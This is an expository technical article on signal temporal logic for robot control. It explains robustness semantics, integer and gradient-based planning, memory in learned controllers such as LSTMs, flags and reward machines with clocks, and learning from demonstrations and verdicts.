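# Learning controllers for signal temporal logic from few demonstrations, and enforcing the specification at run time

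## Signal temporal logic and the control problem

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating timed requirements on real-valued signals, such as the position and speed of a robot. For example, a small car-like robot might have to slow down inside one region, hold the low speed there for four seconds, then drive to a second region and come nearly to rest, without ever touching an obstacle halfway between the two. An engineer can write this task as a single STL formula, and a computer can score any recorded drive against it. It is much harder to find a controller, a rule that picks the steering and acceleration at each moment, that satisfies the formula on every drive. One approach is to train a neural network on the formula itself, with the help of a simulator and a few human drives. Another is to monitor a controller while it runs and correct its actions when they threaten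 to violate the formula. Both approaches use STL to state the requirement, and they can be combined.

The robot and its task come from Leung and Pavone (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced signal temporal logic in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* to check signals against timed properties. In a later paper, they give a typical requirement from circuit simulation: the absolute value of a signal always stays below 6, and whenever a trigger rises, that value drops below 1 within 600 time units and stays there for at least 300.

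Linear temporal logic (LTL), the older language on which STL builds, uses statements that are true or false at each point of a discrete sequence, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". It can express the order of events but not deadlines. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) explain in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* that STL extends LTL to continuous signals and puts explicit time bounds on its operators.

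### The language

A signal here is a finite sequence of states z₀, z₁, …, z_T, sampled at equal time steps. (The original definition allows continuous time, but most methods for finding controllers sample it, so as to have finitely many unknowns.) The smallest formula is a predicate, an inequality μ(z) ≥ c on the state at one moment: "the speed is at most 2 m/s", say, or "the distance to the obstacle is at least 1 m". Larger formulas join predicates with "not", "and" and "or", and with three temporal operators. Each temporal operator carries an interval [a, b], counted from the current time t:

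- "always[a,b] φ" holds if φ holds at every step from t+a to t+b.
- "eventually[a,b] φ" holds if φ holds at one or more of those steps.
- "φ until[a,b] ψ" holds if ψ holds at some step t′ in the interval and φ holds at every step from t up to t′.

An operator without an interval applies through the end of the signal. Operators can be nested, which gives the language its power and most of its difficulty. "Eventually always[0,8] (in the region and slow)" requires the robot, starting at some moment, to stay in the region and remain slow for eight steps. With Leung and Pavone's half-second time step, those eight steps are the four seconds in the example.

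The horizon of a formula is the number of time steps needed to decide it. *Formal Methods for Control Synthesis* (Belta and Sadraddini, 2019) gives the rules for computing it. A predicate has horizon 0. "And" and "or" take the larger horizon of their parts. "Always[a,b]" and "eventually[a,b]" add b to the horizon of what they enclose, and "until[a,b]" adds b to the larger horizon of its two parts. So "always[0,3] eventually[0,2] (s² ≤ 10)" has horizon 3 + 2 = 5, and nothing after step 5 can affect whether it holds.

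### Robustness

A bare verdict of true or false gives no help in improving a trajectory. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, set out the alternative that most later work uses. Robustness, written ρ, is a number computed from a formula and a trajectory. It is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if the trajectory violates it, and its size is the margin. The computation follows the structure of the formula:

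| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| μ(z) ≥ c | μ(z_t) − c |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | min of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | max of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always[a,b] φ | min of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ from t+a to t+b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | max of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ from t+a to t+b |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | max over t′ from t+a to t+b of: the min of ρ(ψ, t′) and all ρ(φ, t″) with t″ from t to t′ |

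In the table, a conjunction has the lowest score among its parts, and a disjunction has the highest. "Always" is a conjunction over time, and "eventually" is a disjunction over time, so the same rules apply to them. For "until", each possible switching time has the score of its lowest-scoring requirement, and the formula's score is the highest of these.

Suppose a robot on a line visits the positions 0, 1, 2, 4, 3.5, and the formula is "eventually x is at least 3, and always x is at most 4.5". For the first part, x − 3 takes the values −3, −2, −1, 1, 0.5, and the maximum is 1. For the second, 4.5 − x takes the values 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 0.5, 1, and the minimum is 0.5. The conjunction takes the smaller of the two, so the robustness is 0.5. The formula still holds if each position shifts by less than 0.5 in either direction. The fourth position determines both the maximum and the minimum, so small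 changes to the other positions do not change the robustness.

Published definitions of "until" differ, sometimes within one paper, on whether the first condition must still hold at the switching time t′. The rule in the table requires it to. For "x is at most 2.5 until x is at least 3", x would then have to be both at most 2.5 and at least 3 at t′. No trajectory can do that, and the trajectory with the same five positions scores −1. If the first condition has to hold only before t′, it scores 0.5. Leung and Pavone's informal account of "until" stops before t′, but their robustness rule includes it.

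For their robot this is more than pedantry. Their formula reads

((eventually always[0,8] cov) until (eventually goal)) and always not obs,

where "cov" means inside the first region at under 2 m/s, "obs" means inside the obstacle, and "goal" means "always (inside the second region at under 0.5 m/s)". Both sides of the "until" begin with "eventually", and the robustness of such a formula can only fall as time passes. The best switching time is therefore always step 0. Under the inclusive rule the "until" collapses into a plain "and"; under the exclusive reading the robot could skip the first region altogether. Moreover, on a finite trajectory "eventually always φ" depends on the last sample alone. The formula thus amounts to this: spend four slow seconds in the first region at some point, be in the second region and nearly at rest at the final step, and never enter the obstacle. The order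 of the visits follows only because the robot must end in the second region. A robot that crossed it early, went back to the first region and returned would satisfy the formula too. Anyone who trains a controller on a formula gets the formula, and not the English sentence beside it.

Belta and Sadraddini count a robustness of exactly zero as satisfaction for formulas without negation, while Kordabad, Mamduhi and Soudjani (2026), in *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants*, avoid this boundary case by requiring a fixed positive margin. The minimum in the robot's formula also compares metres with metres per second. A score of 0.3 may therefore mean 30 cm of clearance or 0.3 m/s of spare speed, and rescaling one predicate can change which one sets the minimum.

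### The synthesis problem

Leung and Pavone state the control problem as follows. The system moves by a known rule

z_{t+1} = f(z_t, u_t, d_t),

where z is the state, u the control and d a random disturbance drawn from a known distribution. The robot may start anywhere in a set of initial states. It may find itself in any of a set of environments, each described by environment parameters that say where the regions and obstacles lie. The task is to find a controller π such that, for every initial state and every environment, the trajectory that π produces under the disturbance satisfies the formula φ over a fixed number of steps (55 for the robot above, or 27.5 seconds).

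Taken literally, this requirement often cannot be met. The disturbance on the robot's steering and acceleration is Gaussian, so there is always a small probability of a push too large for the controller to withstand. In practice, researchers report the share of test trajectories that satisfy the formula.

A neural network controller is a function that turns what the robot has observed into an action, using many adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss is a number that measures how badly the network is doing. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the parameters by small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. Robustness can enter the loss directly because a computer can differentiate it with respect to the trajectory. The network may need the whole past trajectory as its input, because whether the formula is satisfied depends on the whole trajectory.

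Control engineers have had planning methods for decades, and much of the work on STL uses planning instead of looking for the controller π. It searches for one good trajectory from one initial state and recomputes the plan as the robot moves. This is easier than finding π, but it is still hard.

### Planning with integer variables

The difficulty lies in the choices that a formula leaves open. "Eventually x is at least 3" does not fix when, and "reach goal A or goal B" does not fix which. Mixed-integer programming, the optimisation of a cost over some variables that are continuous and others that must be whole numbers, makes each choice explicit. Tumova and colleagues show the encoding for a single "eventually". For each time step t the program has a binary variable δ_t, equal to 0 or 1, and the constraints are

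ρ ≥ μ(z_t) for all t, ρ ≤ μ(z_t) + M(1 − δ_t) for all t, and Σ δ_t ≥ 1,

with M a very large constant. If δ_t = 1, the robustness ρ cannot exceed the score at step t. If δ_t = 0, the large constant makes that constraint idle. At least one δ_t must be 1, and the first set of constraints forces that step to be the one with the highest score. In the worked example the solver has to set the variable for the position 4. Other operators get similar constraints, and a branch-and-bound solver then searches the combinations, discarding whole groups of them when it can show that none would improve on the best plan so far.

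For linear dynamics and suitably convex predicates, this method, unlike the alternatives, finds the best satisfying trajectory whenever one exists, but it can be slow. Kurtz and Lin (2022), in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables*, point out that STL synthesis is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, any method that always finds a solution when there is one must take exponential time in the worst case.

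Planning time can grow steeply with the horizon even in simple problems. Kurtz and Lin planned for a mobile robot that had to avoid an obstacle, spend five steps at one of two targets and reach a goal. The standard encoding, with one binary variable per predicate per time step, took 0.66 seconds for a horizon of 25 steps and 749 seconds, more than a thousand times as long, for 50. Their own encoding uses binary variables only for disjunctions, and the number of variables grows only logarithmically with the number of alternatives in each disjunction. For "always a and eventually b" over 50 steps, it needs 6 binary variables where the standard encoding needs 100. It solved the 50-step robot problem in 13.3 seconds. However, on a puzzle in which the robot had to collect keys before passing through doors, the new encoding still took 1,392 seconds at 50 steps, and the standard one had not finished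 after 7,500 seconds.

The number of binary variables does not fully determine the running time either. With five groups of targets and a horizon of 25, the new encoding had well under half as many binary variables but was five times slower, which Kurtz and Lin attribute to the solver's simplification routines. Belta and Sadraddini had already warned that the method may be surprisingly fast on large problems and too slow on ones that look easy.

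Nonlinear dynamics, such as those of a car, make the control problem harder to solve. Kordabad and colleagues tested a mixed-integer solver on groups of wheeled robots. Each robot had to register at a charging station, reach a goal within twelve steps, and keep clear of an obstacle and the other robots. With a limit of 10,000 seconds per run, the solver succeeded in all ten runs with three or four robots, in three of ten with six robots, and in one of ten with eight.

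### Planning by gradients

The alternative is a gradient-based planner, which uses no integer variables. It treats the whole control sequence as one vector, replaces the sharp "min" and "max" with smooth approximations, and follows the gradient towards higher robustness. It can handle nonlinear dynamics and any differentiable predicate, but it is not complete. Belta and Sadraddini stress that it may miss the best trajectory, and may even fail to find a satisfying one when one exists.

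Kordabad and colleagues give an example in which a system takes a single step to a position u between −1 and 1, and must land either in the interval from 1.5 to 2.5 or in the interval from −1.5 to −0.5. The first interval is out of reach, but u = −0.5 reaches the second. The predicates for the two intervals have margins ¼ − (u − 2)² and ¼ − (u + 1)². The first margin minus the second is 6u − 3, so the unreachable interval has the better score for every u above 0.5. A search that starts at 0.9 moves towards that interval and stops at the limit u = 1, where the margin is −0.75 and no small change improves it. Kordabad and colleagues use the example against a recent reformulation that removes the integer variables without any approximation error, so smoothing does not explain the failure. The problem still contains the choice between the two goals, and a local method's starting point determines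 which one it pursues.

The same thing happened in their test with three robots. One charging station was inside a zone that the robots could not enter until they had registered, so no robot could use it. The exact reformulation still steered the middle robot to that station and failed from both starting trajectories tested.

Their method lists the combinations of choices, ranks them by how nearly a rough first trajectory satisfies each, and solves one ordinary smooth optimization problem per combination until one works. It solved all the cases from three to eight robots in 13 to 135 seconds, a clear improvement on the integer solver. But the planned motion lasts ten seconds, so even the quickest plan took longer to compute than to carry out.

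Leung and Pavone also found gradient-based planning too slow. They adapted a gradient-based planner to their robot, started it from a trained network's output and allowed it three gradient steps at a time. About a tenth of its control decisions still took roughly a second or more, but the robot needs a new action every half second. Tumova and colleagues, by contrast, list low computing requirements among the advantages of gradient-based planning. The two judgements are compatible because gradient-based planning is faster than integer programming on long problems but can still be too slow for real-time control.

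### Why automata do not settle the matter

For LTL there is a standard method that yields a strategy correct by construction. Tumova and colleagues describe it in four steps:

1. Translate the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads the sequence of true statements and accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy the formula.
2. Combine it with a finite model of the robot's movements, so that each state of the product records both where the robot is and how much of the task it has done.
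3. Search the product, as a graph, for a path that leads to a cycle through an accepting state.
4. Read the robot's actions off that path.

When the environment can interfere, the search becomes a game against it, and the result is a strategy that reacts to what the environment does. This approach would suit STL, but it needs a finite model of the robot and a finite automaton for the formula, and both are hard to obtain. The robot's state is continuous, and the usual way to make it finite is to divide the space into cells, whose number grows exponentially with the dimension. The formula has deadlines, so the automaton needs clocks. Ho, Ilyes and colleagues (2022), in *Automaton-Guided Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, note that translating even a related timed logic gives automata with several clocks, which complicates synthesis. Tumova and colleagues add that STL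 synthesis over continuous signals is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle every case. In 2022 Leung and Pavone called designing an equivalent method for STL an open problem.

Ho and colleagues have made partial progress by cutting time into segments, building a finite automaton from the formula, and using it to guide a random search for a trajectory. Yu, Tan and Dimarogonas (2023) point out in *Continuous-time control synthesis under nested signal temporal logic specifications* that this method covers only formulas without nested temporal operators. That would exclude the robot's first task, which uses "eventually always[0,8]".

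### The routes today

A June 2026 survey by Tumova and colleagues summarizes the state of planning well. Integer programming is sound and complete under convexity assumptions, but the computation it needs grows very quickly with the number of binary variables. Newer formulations, which describe free space as a graph of convex sets, have tighter relaxations, so the solver has less to search. Gradient methods scale to systems with many dimensions but often need a good initial guess, sometimes one that already satisfies the formula. If researchers use automata for STL at all, they use them to guide or complement another method.

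Learning does the slow search once, before the robot moves, over many initial states and environments together. The trained network then produces each action in a fraction of the time that a planner needs. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, report that several learning methods for STL bypass automata and use robustness directly, as a reward or through its gradients. They find the combination of logical specifications with recorded demonstrations to be the newest and least developed part of the field. A network trained with robustness gradients can still get stuck in a local optimum, as the planner did at u = 1, and it comes with no proof that its trajectories will satisfy the formula.

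## Why the controller must use the past trajectory

Controllers differ in how much of the robot's history they use. Open-loop control uses none, because all the controls are fixed before the robot starts. State feedback computes each control from the present state, u_t = π(z_t), and trajectory feedback computes it from all the states visited so far, u_t = π(z₀, …, z_t). *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Liu, Mehdipour and Belta, 2020) points out that open-loop control fails once a disturbance pushes the robot off its planned path or an obstacle moves. State feedback corrects such errors, but it is not enough for many STL tasks, because the right next action depends on what the robot has already done.

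### Two robots at the same point

The standard example is "visit A, then B". Liu and colleagues use it, as do Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. Suppose a robot moves along a line by at most 1 per step, region A is x ≤ 0, and region B is x ≥ 4. The robot must reach A within four steps, and whenever it is in A it must reach B within four more steps. One robot starts at 0, inside A, and another starts at 4.

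1. A state-feedback controller is a function, so it gives the same action whenever the position is the same.
2. The robot that started at 0 has been in A and must be in B by step 4. It has to move right at every step, and at step 2 it is at x = 2.
3. The robot that started at 4 must be in A by step 4. It has to move left at every step, and at step 2 it is also at x = 2.
4. From x = 2 one robot must go right and the other left, so every function of the position fails for at least one of them.

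Knowing the time does not help the controller here, because both robots reach x = 2 at the same moment. It would help if the deadlines were looser. If the task were only to visit A and then B within 20 steps, and nothing disturbed the robot, the controller could send every robot to A, hold it there until there was just enough time left to reach B, and then send it right. A robot that had already visited A would visit it a second time and still finish the task. The argument therefore holds only for tasks in which repeating a visit can make the robot fail.

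The state can also happen to include information about the past. If it included velocity, the two robots at x = 2 would be in different states, and a controller that kept each robot moving in its current direction would work for both. This would fail if a push stopped one of them, because its velocity would no longer show which way it had been going.

We could instead add the missing fact to the state. Any trajectory-feedback controller is a state-feedback controller on a larger state (z_t, m_t), where m_t is a memory that a fixed rule updates from m_{t−1} and z_t. The two robots show only that the controller needs some summary of the past, not that it must read the whole trajectory. A summary is adequate if any two histories with the same present state and the same memory can be completed successfully in the same ways.

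### Storing the past itself

The whole past trajectory always gives the controller enough information, but it grows with the horizon. In *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation*, Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025) calculate that for a simulated four-legged robot, 37 numbers per step over 1,024 steps makes a state of nearly 38,000 numbers.

Aksaray and colleagues keep only a recent window of the trajectory. They use reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error from rewards. Their algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a table of the estimated future reward for each pair of state and action, and it assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. For formulas of the form "eventually[0,T] φ" or "always[0,T] φ", they therefore replace the state with the last τ states, where τ is the horizon of the inner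 formula φ plus one, which is just enough to tell whether φ held over the window. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) also measures how far the timing could shift without a violation, so it lengthens the window by the largest shift considered.

The window does not record whether φ held before it began, or how much time remains. Aksaray and colleagues note that both can matter, and they change the objective so that the controller needs neither. For "eventually", the controller receives a reward of e^β at each step where φ has just held and 1 at every other step, and it maximises the sum. They argue that a large β brings the result arbitrarily close to the best probability of satisfaction, but this does not follow when the motion is random. The reward takes only two values, so the expected sum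 ranks controllers by the average number of steps at which φ holds, whatever β is. A controller that achieves φ six times with probability one half therefore scores higher than one that is certain to achieve it once.

### Progress variables

The number of possible windows also grows exponentially with τ. Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, store a "flag" for each temporal subformula instead. For "eventually[0,h] A", the flag jumps to 1 when the robot is in A and then falls by equal amounts to 0, so it works as a countdown. For "always[0,h] A", it climbs while the robot is in A and drops to 0 when the robot leaves. (Their printed update rule has min and max exchanged.)

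In the experiment, a robot patrolled a grid of 36 cells and had to visit both A and B in every window of h steps. The table compares how many Q-values were stored and how long 10,000 training episodes took.

| h | Entries, stored window | Entries, flags | Minutes, stored window | Minutes, flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17,000 | 2,900 | 21 | 6 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 8,100 | 290 | 18 |
| 5 | 8,100,000 | 11,700 | out of memory | 24 |

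With flags, the trained controllers satisfied the formula in 68%, 82% and 84% of runs respectively.

The method covers a fragment with two layers of "always" and "eventually" and no "until". Even in this fragment, the flags can lose the order of events. For example, "eventually (always[0,1] A and eventually[0,5] B)" requires two consecutive samples in A, with B at the first of them or up to five steps later. The flag for A covers the last two samples and the flag for B covers the last six, so a robot that visits B and then spends two steps in A passes the flag test despite visiting them in the wrong order. The flags are exact in the published tests because each of those formulas has either a single window or two of equal length.

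A designer can also write the memory by hand as a reward machine, a finite-state machine whose state records the stage of the task and whose transitions give rewards. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) use STL formulas to trigger the transitions. The robustness of an unfinished run is known only to within an interval, and a transition fires when a bound of that interval crosses a threshold. They recommend formulas with short horizons because a partial run reveals little about the robustness of a formula with a long horizon.

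*About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to reward machines, so they can require, for example, that a taxi collect its passenger by time 14. Once a clock passes the largest constant in the machine, its exact value no longer matters, so the memory stays finite if the clocks take whole-number values. In both approaches, the person who writes the machine must make sure it expresses the intended task.

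### The hidden state of a recurrent network

A recurrent network learns to summarize the past trajectory in a fixed-length vector called the hidden state. At each step, it takes in the new state and the previous hidden state, then produces an action and an updated hidden state. Liu and colleagues train such a network for one formula. *STL2vec* (Hashimoto, Hashimoto and Takai, 2021) also gives the network a vector that represents the formula, so one network can handle several tasks.

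Leung and Pavone use a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, whose hidden state consists of two vectors, a cell c and an output h. In the standard form, the network first computes three "gates" from the new state z_t and the previous output h_{t−1}. Each gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1: a forget gate f_t, an input gate i_t and an output gate o_t. From the same inputs it computes a candidate vector g_t with entries between −1 and 1. Then, entry by entry,

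c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t, and h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t).

Suppose training produces a cell entry that jumps to 1 when the robot is in A. If the forget gate then stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, the entry remains 1, so the network still has a record of the visit many steps later. If the forget gate is 0.98 instead, about a third of the value is left after the 55 steps of Leung and Pavone's task, and if it is 0.9, only 0.3% is left.

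The network's memory is compact and doesn't restrict the specification to a fragment of STL, but nothing guarantees that it keeps the relevant fact. Gradient descent trains the gates to preserve the visit to A only if forgetting it causes failures in training. If every training run reaches a given point with the same history, the network can learn to act on the position alone. It would then fail on a run that reaches that point by another route.

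### An automaton with clocks

An automaton derived from the formula would retain the relevant facts by construction. When Leung and Pavone wrote, there was no method for deriving one from an STL formula. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) now provides such a method for reinforcement learning, and the method accepts arbitrarily nested formulas.

They start from a translation that computer scientists developed for metric interval temporal logic (MITL), which is close to STL but uses true-or-false statements instead of inequalities on real numbers. The translation turns a formula into a one-clock alternating timed automaton. The automaton's states, called locations, mark progress through the formula, and its transitions can test the clock or reset it to zero. "Alternating" means that the automaton can branch in two ways. Only one branch of an "or" has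 to succeed, while an "and" splits the automaton into copies, each with its own clock value, that all have to succeed.

For the rule "whenever in A, reach B within four steps", one copy runs throughout and checks whether the robot is in A. At each moment the robot is in A, another copy starts with its clock at zero. That copy succeeds if the robot reaches B before the clock passes 4 and fails otherwise. The two robots at x = 2 now differ because the one that started in A has a pending copy with clock value 2, and the other has no such copy.

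Brihaye, Estiévenart and Geeraerts (2013) explain in *On MITL and alternating timed automata* that this construction gives an automaton whose size is only proportional to the formula's, but that in general one cannot bound the number of simultaneous copies in advance. According to *MITL Model Checking via Generalized Timed Automata and a New Liveness Algorithm* (2024), the construction is still the first stage of the best translations from MITL to ordinary timed automata, and the tool MightyL carries out the whole process.

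Bozkurt and colleagues give the controller a memory list as an extra input. Each entry has a clock value and a probability for each location. When an "and" splits a copy, the branches share its probability equally, and a branch that resets the clock becomes a new entry. The controller makes the "or" choices as additional actions. Bozkurt and colleagues also treat the predicates as noisy, so a state well inside a region counts as inside with probability 1, and a state exactly on the boundary with probability 0.5. The reward therefore depends on the margin.

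In the worked example, a robot must eventually stay within distance 1 of the point 4, apart from excursions of at most one time unit. The controller has already committed to this, so all the probability is in the watching location.

- At x = 3.1, just inside the boundary, the state counts as inside with probability 0.6. The remaining 0.4 splits, 0.2 going back to watching and 0.2 to a new entry with its clock at 0.
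- After 0.9 time units the robot is at x = 5, exactly on the boundary. Half of the waiting 0.2 counts as having returned in time. The watching copy, which holds 0.8, sends 0.2 to a third entry.
- After another 0.3 units the robot is well inside, at x = 3.8. The third entry succeeds. The 0.1 still waiting in the second fails, because its clock reads 1.2.

The reward at each step is a constant r times the total probability in accepting locations, here 0.9. In the theory, later rewards are multiplied by 1 − r for each step in an accepting location and by 1 − r² for each step elsewhere. A run with all its probability in accepting locations at every step earns r + r(1 − r) + r(1 − r)² + … = 1, the highest possible return. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a controller with an expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. Full reward at every step means no copy has failed or been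 left waiting.

The proposition is sound but applies to few tasks. A location is not accepting while a visit or a deadline is still pending, so a robot that starts outside A and has to go there cannot get a return of exactly 1. With r = 0.01 and 100 steps of waiting, a perfect run has a return of about 0.99.

A return close to 1 also does not imply that satisfaction is likely, because of the equal split. Each step spent clearly inside A halves the probability of the watching copy. After ten such steps, that copy has less than a thousandth of the total probability, so a later visit to A without going back to B barely lowers the return, even though it violates the formula.

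### The cost of a bounded list

The list can grow without limit because each new obligation may need its own clock value. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore cap its length, discarding new entries when it is full and counting their probability as failure. An overflow can only lower the return, so the proposition still holds, but a controller that satisfies the formula may appear to violate it.

Storing intervals of clock values could shorten the list. Bozkurt and colleagues leave this to future work, but Brihaye and colleagues had already shown how to do it for plain acceptance. For example, suppose the rule is "every a is followed by a b between 1 and 2 time units later", with a at times 0.1, 0.2 and 1.9, and b at times 2 and 3. The b at time 2 satisfies the first two obligations, so one interval can represent both. The obligation from time 1.9 has to stay separate because only the b at time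 3 satisfies it.

With well-chosen merges, the number of clock values has a limit that depends only on the formula. For a single operator, this limit is 4 for the interval [0, 30] but 118 for [29, 30]. MITL excludes intervals that consist of a single instant. *On MITL and alternating timed automata over infinite words* (2014) uses the same pairs of clock values for infinite sequences. But the entries in the reward machine also have probabilities, so merging them would need a new rule.

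### What the experiments show about memory

Bozkurt and colleagues tested five simulated systems: a cart with a pole, two robot arms that reach or push, a manipulator and a dexterous hand. In each, the formula concerned one horizontal position x, rescaled to start near 0. The partial task was to move x above 3, then below −3, while always keeping it between −6 and 6. The full task also required x to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps after each visit to a target. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps.

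The baselines received either the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x, or the hidden state of an LSTM with 256 units. All methods used the same learning algorithm for 400,000 steps, with five random seeds. On the partial task, the reward machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and beat the baselines everywhere except on the manipulator, where the baselines were competitive. On the full task, the baselines did much worse, while the reward machine stayed at or near the optimum. A version without the noisy predicates satisfied the formula about as often, but usually with smaller margins.

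These are good results for a method that needs no model of the system, although the proposition does not cover them, because training used a fixed discount of 0.99. They are weaker evidence about memory. The baseline with 500 past values received the whole episode as input, so missing information cannot explain its poor results. The list is also not obviously smaller than those 500 values, since it had room for 50 entries, each with a clock value and several probabilities, which comes to hundreds of numbers.

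The methods also used different rewards. The baselines learned from the robustness of the run so far, while the reward machine method learned from rewards based on the machine's accepting locations. An LSTM trained on the reward machine's rewards would separate the two effects, but the baselines did not include one.

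## What the labelled trajectories supply

The word "label" has three different meanings in this field. A label can be the control that an expert applied at each state, such as the steering and acceleration at every half second of a drive. It can also be a verdict on whether a whole trajectory satisfies the requirement. Or it can be the formula itself, when nobody has written the requirement down and a program has to infer it from examples.

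If the engineer already has the formula, verdicts take very little computation. A computer simulates a drive with the current controller and calculates its robustness. For Leung and Pavone's robot, simulating all 55 steps and scoring the result took about a tenth of a second. But a score of −0.4 does not include the steering angle that would have worked, and its gradient shows only how to do slightly better. The demonstrated control is therefore the scarce label when the formula is known.

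### From full supervision to none

The most fully labelled training sets give a control for every step of every trajectory. Liu and colleagues trained their recurrent network on such a set, with 500 trajectories that satisfied the specification and 20 controls in each, or 10,000 labelled controls in total. Before training could start, a numerical solver had to solve the planning problem hundreds of times to produce these trajectories. This took about two hours, or 14 seconds per trajectory, while training the network took two minutes. For a simpler task, the solver produced 1,000 trajectories in 40 minutes.

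Leung and Pavone's partial supervision lies in the middle. A person with a game controller drove the simulated robot 32 times for the main task. Eight human drives were enough for a second task, in which a car passes a road construction site. The 32 drives total less than 15 minutes, even if each lasted the full 27.5 seconds. The formula scores all the other training trajectories. Leung and Pavone note that approximate solutions from a solver could replace the human drives, though a person might have to refine them.

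In *Safe Model-based Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Liu, Nishioka and Belta (2021) use no demonstrations. They search for a controller using the formula and a model of the system that they learn in the process.

All these methods fix the formula before training. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) instead uses demonstrations labelled with the simple behaviours they show, and introduces the formula only when the robot is deployed. It does this because there are far too many possible instructions to train on one by one. If an instruction can name any of M events at each of K stages, there are M^K instructions.

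### What a demonstration adds to a formula

Demonstrations can lead training past a poor local optimum. Leung and Pavone trained one controller on the formula alone, and it learned to pass the obstacle only on the right. The robot never reached the first region when that region lay on the left. When they added the human drives to training, the controller passed on either side, depending on the scene. The formula had not changed and the successful routes were always available, but gradient descent had not found them without the demonstrations.

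The demonstrations also reflect preferences that the formula leaves out. Robustness depends only on the quantities in the formula, so a robot that makes a pointless loop on its way to the goal can score as high as one that drives straight there, provided both arrive in time. An engineer could discourage the loop by penalizing long paths or large controls, but would have to think of every such preference and give it a weight. The demonstrations supply these preferences without anyone having to list them. The evidence for this benefit is weaker than for the first, because Leung and Pavone measured robustness but supported the claim of natural driving with plots of the trajectories.

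### Why imitation alone falls short

Simply copying the demonstrations is unreliable because a small error takes the robot to a state slightly different from any in the data. The network has to extrapolate there, so the next error is likely to be larger.

If a controller has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the demonstrated paths and never returns, it leaves them in 42% of 55-step runs and spends an average of 13 steps off them. Doubling the length of the task more than triples the time spent off the paths. If the controller could correct each error at the next step, the average over 55 steps would be about half a step. The model without recovery is pessimistic, since real controllers do sometimes recover, but it shows why an error rate that looks negligible on the demonstrations can make a long task fail. Manganaris and colleagues list poor generalisation outside the training conditions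 as a well-known weakness of learned controllers.

One remedy is to generate the data with a solver. Liu and colleagues pushed the system off course during data generation, with random obstacles in one task and random disturbances in the other, and the solver computed a suitable control from wherever the system ended up. The network was therefore trained on many examples of recovery. A person who records eight drives cannot cover the possible deviations this way.

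With partial supervision, the computer can simulate a drive from states that no demonstration visits, score it with the formula, and adjust the network. The demonstrations then only have to show a good kind of route. However, Leung and Pavone's loss always includes the formula, so their tests do not show how badly imitation alone would have done.

### When nobody has written the formula

So far we have assumed that the engineer knows the requirement. Inferring it from good demonstrations alone is harder, because many formulas fit them equally well.

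In this example, a delivery robot has two demonstrations, "pickup, deliver" and "pickup, move, deliver". Both satisfy every requirement in the table. The other columns show which further runs satisfy each requirement.

| Requirement | move, move | pickup, move | pickup, pickup, deliver | pickup, move, move, deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything is allowed | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Every pickup is eventually followed by a delivery | yes | no | yes | yes |
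| A delivery eventually happens | no | no | yes | yes |
| After every pickup comes a delivery, with no other pickup in between | yes | no | no | yes |
| Only the two demonstrated runs are allowed | no | no | no | no |

The first requirement is useless, and the last would forbid the robot from taking even one step more than the demonstrator did. The two demonstrations give no reason to prefer any of the three in between. More good demonstrations would help rule out requirements that are too strict, but no number of them can rule out a requirement that allows anything.

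Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, recall that Gold proved in 1967 that positive examples alone cannot, in general, identify such a requirement exactly. Their method makes the problem solvable by imposing two conditions. The formula may not exceed a chosen size, and no other formula within that size may fit the examples while accepting a strictly smaller set of runs. The second condition excludes a formula that allows every run, while the size limit makes it hard for a formula to list the demonstrations one by one. Several formulas can still meet both conditions, and the user's choice of size determines how strict the result is. The learned formula describes the examples concisely but need not be the rule that the demonstrator was following.

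### Asking for verdicts

Negative examples help much more. In the table, rejecting "pickup, pickup, deliver" eliminates three of the five requirements at once. The program in Roy and Huang's *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) lists the formulas up to a given size that fit all verdicts so far, picks two that classify some run differently, and asks the teacher about that run, so either answer eliminates at least one formula.

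The delivery robot is their introductory example, with the fourth requirement in the table as the target. The program found it after 16 verdicts, or 20 without a hint that a pickup should lead to a delivery. Across 36 target formulas, it always found a formula equivalent to the target when it compared all the remaining candidates. It needed ten initial verdicts and then, on average, 6.2 more if any run was possible, or 2.5 more in simulated environments where it could query only feasible runs. For the largest targets, it generated about four million formulas and needed 21 verdicts in all, close to the roughly 22 it would take to reduce four million candidates to one if each verdict halved them.

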